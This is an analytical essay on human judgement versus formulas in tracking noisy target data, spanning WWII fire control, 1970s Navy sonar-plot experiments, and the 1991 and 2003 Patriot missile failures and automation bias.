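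It was difficult to decide how many past readings to use when estimating a target's speed. If a radar gives one position a second, each with an independent error of 20 yards, a least-squares line through the last 10 readings has a typical speed error of 2.2 yards a second. This causes a miss of 44 yards over a 20-second shell flight. With 20 readings, the speed error falls to about 0.8 yards a second and the miss to about 16 yards. Doubling the number of readings cuts the error by almost two-thirds because the readings also span about twice as much time.

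Suppose the aircraft turns, changing its speed in one direction by 30 yards a second. Ten seconds later, the 10-second line contains only readings from after the turn and gives the right speed. The 20-second line still has half its readings from before the turn, so its speed is wrong by about 15 yards a second and the shell misses by about 300 yards.

The lag is worse just after a turn. A least-squares slope is equivalent to an average of all the speeds during the period, weighted by a parabola that is highest in the middle and falls to zero at both ends, so the newest motion counts for very little. Five seconds after the turn, a line fitted to 20 seconds of data reflects only about 16 per cent of the change. Shortening the period speeds recovery but lets in more noise, so no fixed length is best for both steady flight and a turn.

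Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had proposed a more general solution during the war. It used the statistics of past flight paths to find the prediction with the smallest average squared error. Blackman, Bode and Shannon doubted that this was the right measure. A shell that misses by 600 yards does no less damage than one that misses by 300, but squaring the error makes the miss count as four times as bad. A gunner would accept a few enormous misses in return for more bursts close to the aircraft. Blackman, Bode and Shannon also preferred to think of a flight as a series of steady stretches with sudden changes between them, so one of a circuit's most important properties was how long it took to recover from a change.

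An observer with a telescope can see an aircraft bank before its recorded positions show a turn. A circuit that receives only positions cannot detect the turn that early, and the observer's knowledge is useless unless there is a way to enter it into the equipment.

On American warships, the crew could intervene in the anti-aircraft calculations. The system had a director on deck and a mechanical computer, the Mark 1, below. The computer's manual, *OP 1064*, lists four methods of controlling the calculated rates: local, manual, semi-automatic and automatic. The officer in the director could estimate the aircraft's heading, speed and rate of climb and send those to the computer. The computer corrected its own rates while the crew members who aimed the director and measured the range held down keys. An operator who knew he had lost the target could release his key, a form of gating that kept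 bad readings out of the calculation.

Even on the most automatic ships of the Second World War, people supplied the first estimates, chose the target and watched the fall of shot. *More Deadly*, a 1931 newspaper report on British naval fire control, had said that "the human element has been largely eliminated", which was true of much of the arithmetic. Radar plotters also had to use judgement, because errors in bearing made a steady course look crooked. American instructors put slight waves into the tracks of their practice problems so that trainees would see them before a real raid.

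### How many errors the checks caught

The manuals clearly show that designers expected wrong inputs and built in ways for people to find them, but they give much less information about how often people did. *Rangekeeper Mark I, Mod. 3* explains what a difference in slope means, but gives no figures for how many wrong settings operators found, how long this took or how often they altered a correct setting because of a bad range. The published trials of the Dreyer and Argo systems compared whole systems, so they do not isolate the effect of a person discarding a point.

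Analysts had the records they needed to count how often plotters judged rangefinder readings correctly. Crews used the Mark 2 board to record spots, deflection settings and the times of salvos, and *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* calls this record invaluable for analysis after firing. Its chapter on exterior ballistics includes a section on such analysis. The US Army's *Coast Artillery Field Manual* on anti-aircraft gunnery sets out the duties of a record section at target practice. By comparing the rangefinder readings, the faired line and the true range, an analyst could have counted the bad readings that a plotter rejected, the bad ones the plotter accepted and the good ones the plotter rejected. Navies may have done this, and the results may be in an archive, but the standard accounts include no such count.

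Practice results would have needed cautious handling in any case. According to Carlson, crews in the 1890s hit with 20 to 33 per cent of their shots in exercises but with fewer than 5 per cent in war, at similar ranges. A plotter who reliably caught errors in calm weather with a towed target might have caught far fewer at Jutland. Direct measurements of hand fairing against formulas exist from 1970 to 1972, but they used sonar readings.

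## Sonar plots, 1970 to 1972: people compared with formulas

In 1970, American submarine crews still drew lines by hand through doubtful readings, which now came from sonar. A computer could fit a line to the same points, so researchers could compare a person with a formula. Of two studies for the US Navy, one dealt with discarding absurd points and the other with drawing a smooth line through noisy ones. An operator had once done both jobs together on the Dreyer Table's range plot.

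### Deleting readings with a light pen

*The Use of Interactive Graphics to Reduce and Eliminate Errors* (Soley, 1970) starts from the intuition that a person can remove erroneous readings by examining the data. The setting was a computer game at the University of Pennsylvania in which one player commanded a submarine and the other an opposing task force. Each player saw the opponent's movements as a series of sonar readings on a screen. A player who thought a reading was wrong touched it with a light pen, which made it blink. One button restored a blinking reading. Another sent the remaining readings to the computer, which calculated a new course and speed from those alone.

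The main example has eight readings at 15-second intervals. A player can keep or delete each one, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible selections, including all of them and none. Soley gives the results for three:

| Readings used | Course | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 187° | 8 knots |
| Four chosen by the player | 153° | 11 knots |
| First and last only | 013° | 4 knots |

The first and last readings alone make the ship appear to be going almost the opposite way. Soley points out that a weapon fired on a wrong estimate could easily miss even if it went exactly where the crew intended.

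The answers probably vary this much because the readings cover only 105 seconds. At 8 knots, a ship moves about 470 yards in that time. The computer gave the ship's range as 28.07. If that is in nautical miles, a bearing error of one degree moves a plotted position by almost 1,000 yards. In a second example, with twelve readings, deleting readings hardly changed the answer. Five chosen readings gave a course of 057 degrees at 5 knots, and all twelve gave the same course at 4 knots.

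Soley calls the estimate from the chosen readings more reliable, but does not give the ship's true course or test how well players chose. The examples therefore show how much deleting readings changes the estimate, but not whether it makes the estimate more accurate. The computer running the game presumably stored the true course, so comparing the estimates with it would have been easy.

A player who doesn't know the true course can judge only by how well the remaining readings agree, and deleting readings can improve the agreement even if the deleted ones were correct. Any two readings fit a straight line perfectly, and a player who deletes all but two of eight readings can choose from 28 pairs. In the example, players could find support for a northward or southward course, whichever they expected.

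### Fairing a curve through noisy bearings

A submarine that only listens can measure a target's direction but not its distance. Crews worked out the distance from the bearing rate, which is how fast that direction changes. Wagner, an operations analyst who wrote a short history of these methods, thinks the most famous is probably the one Lieutenant John Ekelund devised in 1958. The submarine changes course, and to find the distance the crew divides the change in the submarine's speed across the line of sight by the resulting change in the bearing rate.

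Suppose the submarine goes from 8 knots across the line of sight in one direction to 8 knots in the other, a change of 540 yards a minute. If the target is 20,000 yards away, the bearing rate should change by 1.55 degrees a minute. A crew that underestimates this change by 0.1 degrees a minute gets a range of about 21,400 yards. At 40,000 yards, the true change is only 0.77 degrees a minute, and the same mistake gives a range of about 46,000 yards. Doubling the distance roughly quadruples the range error, as it did with optical rangefinders.

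To find the bearing rate, a plotter marked each sonar bearing on graph paper against time, drew a smooth curve through the marks, and read its slope with a transparent template. Olson and Laxar (1972), in *Performance on the Expanded Time Bearing Plot*, tested how noise in the bearings affected this work. They made up twelve target tracks, added noise to the true bearings and had subjects plot the results. Each plot had 31 bearings, one every 30 seconds for 15 minutes of simulated time. The subjects recorded 14 bearings and six bearing rates from their curve.

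The first experiment used twelve enlisted men waiting to start Submarine School, none of whom had made such a plot before. Each man saw either random or correlated noise, at three levels. The second experiment used nine participants in a 30-day confinement study. Four were civilians and five were Navy sonar technicians, only one of whom reported extensive experience with the plot. Each person made 24 plots, with both kinds of noise at medium and high levels.

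In both experiments, the bearing errors fell on either side of the truth without a consistent lean, but their size depended on the conditions. In this table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the condition had no effect:

| What made the errors larger | Bearings, first experiment | Bearings, second experiment | Rates, first experiment | Rates, second experiment |
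|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated instead of random noise | p < 0.05 | p < 0.001 | Not significant | p < 0.05 |
| A higher level of noise | p < 0.001 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.001 | p between 0.05 and 0.10 |
| Being near the ends of the plot | p < 0.05 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.001 |

Olson and Laxar give average error sizes for the second experiment, with civilians and Navy subjects separate. They left one of the five technicians out of this comparison because he was older and more senior than the others, so it is four people against four:

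| Noise | Bearing error, civilians (degrees) | Bearing error, Navy (degrees) | Rate error, civilians (degrees a minute) | Rate error, Navy (degrees a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, correlated | 0.481 | 0.474 | 0.169 | 0.133 |
| Medium, correlated | 0.396 | 0.321 | 0.143 | 0.116 |
| High, random | 0.360 | 0.234 | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| Medium, random | 0.245 | 0.197 | 0.118 | 0.074 |

A bearing error of 0.474 degrees misplaces a target 40,000 yards away by only about 330 yards. Rate errors are more serious, because an error of 0.1 degrees a minute shifted the range by 6,000 yards in the example above. The average rate error ran from 25 per cent of the true rate for Navy subjects with medium random noise to 74 per cent for civilians with high correlated noise.

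### Why correlated noise did more harm

Olson and Laxar describe how they generated the noise in enough detail to calculate how much of it a plotter could have averaged out. For each bearing with random noise, their program added twelve new random numbers between 0 and 1, subtracted six from the sum and scaled the result. For correlated noise, it replaced only one of the previous twelve numbers each time, so each error had a correlation of 11/12 with the one before.

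The program probably always replaced the oldest number. If so, each error had some effect for almost six minutes, and a 15-minute plot contained only two or three independent stretches of noise. Averaging twelve successive bearings would reduce independent errors to 29 per cent of their original size, but correlated errors only to 82 per cent.

Correlated noise is also harder to see, because the marks drift together and already look like a smooth curve. A plotter who follows them carefully will draw the wrong curve.

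Experience seems to have helped much less with correlated noise than with random noise. The Navy subjects' bearing errors were 35 per cent smaller than the civilians' when random noise was high, but less than 2 per cent smaller when correlated noise was high. The groups were very small, and the civilians came from a local programme for disadvantaged people, so the groups may have differed in schooling as well as in sonar experience.

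Correlated noise caused the same trouble for the formula in the experiments as it did for the people. Olson and Laxar concluded that the only way to remove the effect was to remove the noise. Their conclusion holds unless the plotter has an independent check, such as a second sonar.

### Smooth curves, a sharp bend and the ends of the plot

The formula was a third-degree polynomial in time, t, of the form a + bt + ct² + dt³. A computer fitted it to each set of bearings by least squares and calculated its slope. The formula was more accurate than the people on eleven of the twelve tracks. The difference was significant in both experiments, for bearings (p < 0.01 and p < 0.001) and for rates (p < 0.05 and p < 0.01), but it was fairly small, especially for bearings.

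Engineers had expected computers to have this advantage. In *Mathematical Concepts of the Automatic Statistical Processing Fire Control Computer*, Gagnon and Callanon (1961) of the submarine builder Electric Boat described a curve drawn by eye as only an approximation to the least-squares fit. They wanted to compare their proposed computer with hand plots but had no measurements of human error, so they assumed that the plotters fitted their curves perfectly. Olson and Laxar supplied some of these measurements eleven years later.

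The eleven tracks suited the formula. Their bearings changed in smooth curves that a cubic can follow closely, and least squares makes efficient use of all 31 readings when the errors are random and roughly normal. The noise included no gross errors, such as a miscopied bearing, so the experiments didn't test whether people would ignore a wild reading that distorted the formula's fit.

In the twelfth track, Problem 4, the bearing rate changed sharply, as it might during a turn or a close pass. It was 0.40 degrees a minute at minute 4, 2.00 at minute 6 and 0.20 at minute 8. Both the people and the formula badly underestimated the peak, but the people were significantly more accurate on all three measures of bearing rate. They were also closer on the bearings themselves.

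A cubic probably could not have followed this track, although Olson and Laxar thought that in principle it should have been able to. The slope of a cubic is a parabola, and a parabola that passes through those three rates falls to about −5 degrees a minute at minutes 2 and 10, when the real bearing was still moving slowly in its original direction. The least-squares fit was therefore a compromise that flattened the peak. A person with a pencil can avoid this by drawing a gentle line, then a steep one, then another gentle one.

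Problem 4 was a single track, which each of the twelve men in the first experiment plotted once. Olson and Laxar were cautious about generalising from it and left it out of the main comparison because its results were so different. The formula's overall lead therefore applies only to the smoother tracks. A formula designed for sudden changes might also have beaten the people on Problem 4.

People also did relatively well near the ends of the plots, where each reading has more influence on the fitted curve. For a cubic fitted to 31 evenly spaced readings with independent errors, the bearing is about 2.4 times as uncertain at the last reading as in the middle, and the slope 3.7 times. The end of a fitted cubic can bend sharply toward a few noisy points. A plotter who knows how ships usually move may be reluctant to draw that bend.

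Olson and Laxar say in their summary that people were superior at the ends. Their detailed results support only the weaker claim that the formula lost more of its accuracy there when estimating rates, and even this did not show up on every measure in both experiments.

The ends of the plot matter because a plotter at sea is always working at the most recent end. According to Olson and Laxar, crews usually estimated the bearing rate for the last four to six points. In the experiments, the last rate estimate was for minute 12, when the subjects could already see six later readings. The subjects also worked at their own pace, and neither the target nor their own submarine manoeuvred in response to events. Olson and Laxar regarded the results as the best a plotter could do and expected larger errors at sea. They did not test whether the formula's advantage over people would be larger or smaller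 there.

### True readings that look wrong

A plotter who deletes readings by hand can throw out the first evidence of a turn, just as a narrow gate can. Suppose a target's bearing has been changing by 0.2 degrees a minute, then the target turns and the rate becomes 0.6. The bearings have independent errors of about 0.3 degrees, and the plotter deletes any that fall more than 0.6 degrees from the old line. Ninety seconds after the turn, the true bearing is 0.6 degrees from the line, so the plotter deletes about half the new readings. After three minutes, the plotter deletes nearly all of them. The remaining readings are those whose errors happened to bring them back towards the old line, so the plot looks tidy and the target still appears to be on its old course.

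One precaution is to watch for several deviations in a row on the same side. Six independent errors in a row will all fall on the same side about one time in 32, so a run of six is fairly good evidence of a turn. But such runs are normal when the noise is correlated. Olson and Laxar warned that noise could hide a manoeuvre or lead a plotter to report one that had not happened.

Gagnon and Callanon designed their computer to treat a run of deviations as a possible turn, or "zig". It would extend the fitted curve and compare it with the new bearings for about two minutes. Because noise also causes deviations, it could then calculate only the probability that the target had turned. If a zig seemed certain enough, the computer would discard the readings from before the turn and start a new curve. A gate instead keeps the old readings and rejects the new ones. Both respond to the same disagreement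 between old and new readings, so a crew needs other evidence to choose between them, such as the sound of the target's propellers changing speed.

Soley includes one set of readings from a ship that was turning. Two different selections of the readings gave speeds of 12 and 15 knots, but no selection could give the right course for the whole period, because the course was changing. The game made a mistaken deletion easy to undo, since it stored each new estimate as a separate record and let the player put readings back. A plotter working on paper could get much the same protection by crossing out a doubtful mark lightly instead of erasing it.

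Analysts who study the data later can make the same mistake, even though they don't have to decide when to fire. *The Navy passive ranging problem* (1991) describes work that used records from realistic exercises to study when a submarine commander should fire at another submarine. It warns that when data on human decisions are hard to understand, it is easy to discard them as "contaminated" or "full of errors". In this case, a closer look at the records led to surprising conclusions.

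### Later tests of outlier rejection

Psychologists have since tested directly whether people can ignore bad points. *Outlier Detection and Rejection in Scatterplots* (Ciccione, Dehaene and Dehaene, 2022) reports three experiments with ten people in each. Every plot had 18 points, up to four of them outliers, and appeared for a tenth of a second. Participants then rotated a line on the screen to match the trend.

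In the first experiment, nobody mentioned outliers, and the participants did not reject them. Their lines tilted towards the outliers almost exactly as much as a standard formula's did. In the second, the instructions told participants to ignore outliers, which reduced the bias but did not remove it. In the third, before setting the line, participants had to report whether they had seen an outlier. They then ignored extreme outliers, more than about 3.6 standard deviations from the trend, and did better on these than a statistical model that gave less weight to suspicious points. But milder outliers still biased their lines, even when they had just reported seeing one.

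The participants also reported outliers in 40 to 50 per cent of the plots that had none. Their threshold seemed to be about two standard deviations. With 18 good points, chance alone will put at least one beyond that distance in roughly half of all plots. A sonar plotter who used the same threshold to delete readings would therefore regularly lose good data, even from a target on a steady course.

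These results may overstate the problem, because a plotter has minutes to look at the marks and knows which came last. *Comparing the effect of single outliers and outlier clusters on trend estimation* contrasts them with a 2017 experiment by Correll and Heer, in which a separate cluster of outliers did not affect people's trend lines. Ignoring a cluster is useful if its points are false, but the readings just after a turn can also form a cluster, and a plotter should not ignore those.

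Hydrographers, who map the seabed with sonar, must also decide which readings to delete. Checking by eye is slow, and *Hybrid Machine Learning and CUBE Method for Multibeam Data Cleaning* (2025) calls it tedious and subjective. Hydro International's *Multibeam Data Processing* describes a 2011 survey of the harbour at Setúbal, Portugal, that compared depths from a program called CUBE with depths that a hydrographer had validated. The two sets of depths differed on average by less than half the maximum permitted uncertainty. The large differences were mainly over irregular seabed, much as the cubic had most trouble with the sharp bend in Problem 4. The hydrographer's depths served as the standard, so the survey could not show which depths were right where the two sets disagreed. Unlike a survey boat, which can go back and measure a doubtful rock again, a submarine crew cannot retake a bearing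 from two minutes ago.

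## The Patriot missile: a clock error in 1991 and false tracks in 2003

Patriot is a mobile, radar-guided missile system that the US Army has used since the 1980s, first against aircraft and later mainly against ballistic missiles. Its crew mostly sees symbols that a computer has derived from radar readings, whereas sonar plotters could see the bearings through which they drew their curves. In 1991, one battery rejected correct readings of a missile and never fired. In 2003, batteries fired twice at missiles that did not exist and killed three friendly aircrew.

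### From radar echo to symbol

According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, a Patriot battery has one radar, eight launchers and an engagement control station, the van where the operators sit. A battalion usually has six batteries, and a coordination centre directs them.

The radar's pulses bounce off an object, which appears on the operators' screens as a plot. The computer joins successive plots into a track and classifies the object, mainly by how it flies. A tactical ballistic missile, such as Iraq's Scud, falls from a great height at several times the speed of sound. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's transmissions. The computer also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. The operators see the classification as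 a symbol.

The crew is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires without waiting for approval. The crew can still abort a missile in flight.

Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an older system meant to stop the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, according to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, heard this from one of the contractor's engineers. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes in classifying tracks are much more likely. Its automatic mode also gave operators few ways to influence the computer's decisions during the process. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

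### Dhahran, 1991: a third of a second

Patriot first faced Scud missiles in the Gulf War of 1991. The Scuds flew at about 3,750 miles an hour, two and a half times as fast as the Soviet aircraft Patriot was originally designed to counter. This left crews too little time to take part in each engagement, so they switched to automatic mode. The designers had also expected a battery to run for only a few hours before it moved. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in place to guard cities and bases, and at least one ran for days.

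When the radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be when the radar next scanned for it. The computer then processed only echoes from a region around that point, called the range gate. An echo inside the gate confirmed that the object was a Scud. This gating worked only if the computer had the correct time.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer had to convert into seconds. One-tenth has no exact binary form, just as one-third has no exact decimal form. The computer's 24-bit registers cut the endless fraction short, which made each tenth about 0.000000095 seconds too small. An hour contains 36,000 tenths, so the calculated time fell behind by about 0.0034 seconds an hour. GAO gives the effect on the range gate, to which the last column adds the shift as a share of the gate, extrapolated from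 Israeli measurements:

| Hours running | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

When the gate shifted by 50 per cent or more, the target lay outside it and the system could not track the target. The distances in the table imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far too large for the system to track the missile.

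The computer needs only the time between two detections to predict a missile's next position, so a slowly growing error common to both times should cancel. The usual explanation for why it didn't is that programmers had improved the time conversion in some parts of the software but not in others, so the computer was subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one.

On 25 February 1991, Alpha Battery, which was defending the air base at Dhahran, had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud approached. Because the gate was in the wrong place, the system could not track the missile, and the battery did not engage it. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. Another 97 people were wounded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

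The operators had little chance of noticing the fault on their screens. A misplaced gate keeps a real missile from becoming a track, so the screen stays empty, as it does when nobody is attacking, and gives the crew nothing to question. Another battery that had restarted more recently could have provided an independent check, but only if somebody was comparing the two in the seconds available.

The crew knew, or could easily have found out, how long the computer had been on, but nobody had told them that they needed to restart it regularly. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. With a restart every 12 hours, the gate would never have shifted by more than 30 per cent, and the battery would have been out of action for at most three minutes a day.

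The Army had the necessary information two weeks earlier. On 11 February, the office in Alabama that managed Patriot received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. At that rate, 2.5 per cent an hour, the shift would reach the limit after 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials did not use the data to calculate this time because they assumed other users were not running their systems for eight hours at a time.

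The officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February, they told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that a fix was on its way, but they did not say how long "very long" was. Alpha Battery must have last restarted its system around that day. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because arranging wartime transport took ten days.

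Data from recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their Patriots revealed the error. American commanders also had portable recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the devices might shut the system down unexpectedly. That worry was reasonable during a missile campaign, but it left the Army dependent on Israeli data to find the fault.

### The Tornado, March 2003

In the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol on the screen showed it heading straight at the battery. The crew's main job was to watch for ballistic missiles, but its rules of engagement allowed it to fire in self-defence. The operators sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no reply and fired.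 The Patriot missile struck the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. Several checks could have shown that the aircraft was friendly, or that its transponder had failed. The two relevant IFF modes were Mode 4, which is encrypted, and Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used.

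| Check | Why it did not prevent the shot |
|---|---|
| Ground crew's IFF test before the flight | Mode 4 worked at the time; procedures did not require a test of the other modes |
| Check by a British missile unit that regularly queried departing aircraft | The unit did not report a fault |
| Navigator's check in flight | The switches were set correctly, but the cockpit might not show a power failure in the IFF |
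| Battery's Mode 4 query | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado did not reply |
| Battery's Mode 1 query | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Wider air picture from battalion headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbour |

The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission. It also concluded that the missing Mode 1 codes had made the accident more likely. The second conclusion is less certain, because a power failure could have disabled both Mode 4 and Mode 1. The radio link to headquarters was a better independent check, because somebody there could have known that two Tornados were due back even if neither transponder worked.

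The lack of a reply was also weak evidence of an enemy, because neither an Iraqi missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would have answered. Crews had a procedure for returning with a failed IFF, but they could use it only if they knew about the failure.

The other evidence was the flight profile, which the computer compared with very broad criteria covering the many types of anti-radiation missile worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew had also trained to recognise generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms.

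According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the difference affects how much anyone could have expected of the crew. An operator with a minute might have reached the neighbouring battery by radio, while one with ten seconds could more or less only choose whether to believe the symbol. A crew that wrongly ignores a real anti-radiation missile may be killed by it.

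US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules, and investigators found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules among the causes of the shootdown.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

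After the Tornado was lost, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby to allow another check before any further launch. The system could still track and classify targets in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened, based on Central Command's summary. One battery reported an Iraqi missile to the coordination centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front reported a missile too and concluded that it and the troops it was defending were the target. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

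The tactical director at the coordination centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The computer already had a target, so once a launcher was ready, the system fired two missiles, killing one of the F/A-18 pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White.

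The standby procedure failed because readying a launcher served two purposes. It was a routine preparation that an officer would want to make early, while still unsure about the target, but with the batteries in automatic mode it was also the final permission to fire. The check would have worked if someone had first switched the batteries to semi-automatic mode, or if firing had needed a separate order. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reformatted copy of an NBC report, quotes the official summary's statement that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated", but the summary did not explain how.

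A longer look may not have helped, because the director would have seen the same reports, which agreed with one another. Suppose each battery has a 1 in 100 chance of showing a false missile at a given moment. If the errors are independent, the chance that both show one is 1 in 10,000. If the errors have a common cause, such as interference or the same software flaw, the chance can be as high as 1 in 100, in which case the second report adds almost no evidence that the missile is real. An air controller who knew where the Navy's aircraft were would have been a better source than a second Patriot battery.

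Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. According to Central Command, the operators mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. In 2007, Hawley also described the track as a misclassified aircraft, but in *Patriot Wars* he attributes it to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type that uses its own seeker to steer into its target. In the book's version, there was nothing where the computer had placed the ballistic missile, so the seeker found no missile and locked on to a nearby aircraft. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew it was engaging an F/A-18.

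An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found that there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the missiles. Hawley thought this was hindsight. White's father said that White had reported seeing the missiles launch and that they destroyed the aircraft in less than ten seconds, leaving very little time to abort. Central Command announced in December 2004 that nobody would be disciplined.

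### Why the crews trusted the symbols

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question led to an Army Research Laboratory study, for which Hawley's team read papers from the inquiries, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

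American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 per cent. With so few engagements, the underlying rate is very uncertain, and a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. Even a rate of 2 per cent would be worrying for a system that operates among friendly aircraft.

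Hawley found that the Army had known from a series of operational tests that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks. Software updates did not fully solve the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. The developers assumed that operators would compensate for these errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

Patriot's culture stressed "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Much of this confidence came from the Army's belief that Patriot had done very well against Scuds in the 1991 war. That record is disputed. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the long argument over the Army's studies, which two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology challenged. Anecdotal reports from 1991 also described automatic mode nearly causing attacks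 on friendly aircraft, but since none were lost, the Army did not change course. It went on to reduce crews' training and the experience they needed.

The remaining training was largely what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills". Crews learned to carry out a procedure quickly and correctly, and their evaluations measured how well they did so. They had little practice deciding whether a track made sense. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the key positions at the battery and the coordination centre. The board considered Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

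Hawley calls the result automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence. He places most of the responsibility on designers, trainers and commanders, because the operators had done what the Army taught them. He also thinks it unrealistic to expect people to stay highly alert for hours while nothing happens, and argues that a poorly trained crew in effect turns an automated system into a fully automatic one.

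Hawley had warned the Army about this in a 1992 working paper, which one of the investigators told him "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in Iraq. This makes his explanation more convincing than one devised only after the accidents, although he says specialists in his field can predict the kinds of error much better than their timing or number. The British inquiry and the Army's board also criticised the training, but the findings were not entirely independent because the investigations shared evidence. Nobody compared well-trained and poorly trained crews facing the same false tracks, so it is hard to say how often better training would have prevented a launch.

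### The case for automatic fire

At the speed GAO gives, a Scud travels almost 17 kilometres in ten seconds. An operator who spends that time confirming a track may lose the chance to intercept the missile, and people approving each shot could be overwhelmed if many missiles arrive at once. For this reason, Hawley does not oppose highly automated missile defence, and he warns that crews can also trust the machine too little.

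The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq "a substantial success". Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces.

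*Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) reports a more sceptical view from Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information. She said that Patriot had faced no Scuds this time, only slower missiles that were easier to hit, and that it could not handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board accepted that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as Scuds had. But their short range made the task harder, as did the need to hit them high up in case they carried chemical warheads.

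The board was much less satisfied with Patriot's record around friendly aircraft and identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships did not reliably share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's largely automatic procedures were designed for heavy missile attacks, which it did not face in Iraq.

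Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missiles. If the system labelled even one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would show about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of the missile symbols would be wrong. The same error rate might be acceptable during a massed attack on an area with few friendly aircraft.

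One compromise is to use automatic mode only for ballistic missiles, which are faster than any aircraft and leave the least time to decide. This would have helped the Tornado, which the computer had labelled as an anti-radiation missile, but not the F/A-18, because the battery that fired on it was set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles and the computer reported one.

Taking the firing decision away from the battery could also delay the response to a real missile. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, required its own specific authorisation for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile would often arrive before the authorisation. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign and, by luck, there were no more ballistic missiles that it needed to stop. The rule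 prevented further fratricides, but how many missiles it would have let through is unknown.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It expected future wars to be harder because Patriot would face aircraft and missiles at the same time. The recommendation would be hardest to follow in those conditions, where the board thought it most necessary, because operators would have more tracks to question and less time for each.

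### Changes since 2003

The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, which would catch a fault that a ground test had missed. The commander also recommended that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every type of IFF failure, so that a crew would know when to use the procedure for returning without IFF.

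The US Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. It added oversight to the chain of command for firing decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors now teach operators to query the system and look for evidence that a classification is right or wrong. The Army also developed new software and tried a Fire Coordination Center, a larger command post meant to give decision-makers a better picture than two people in a van could have.

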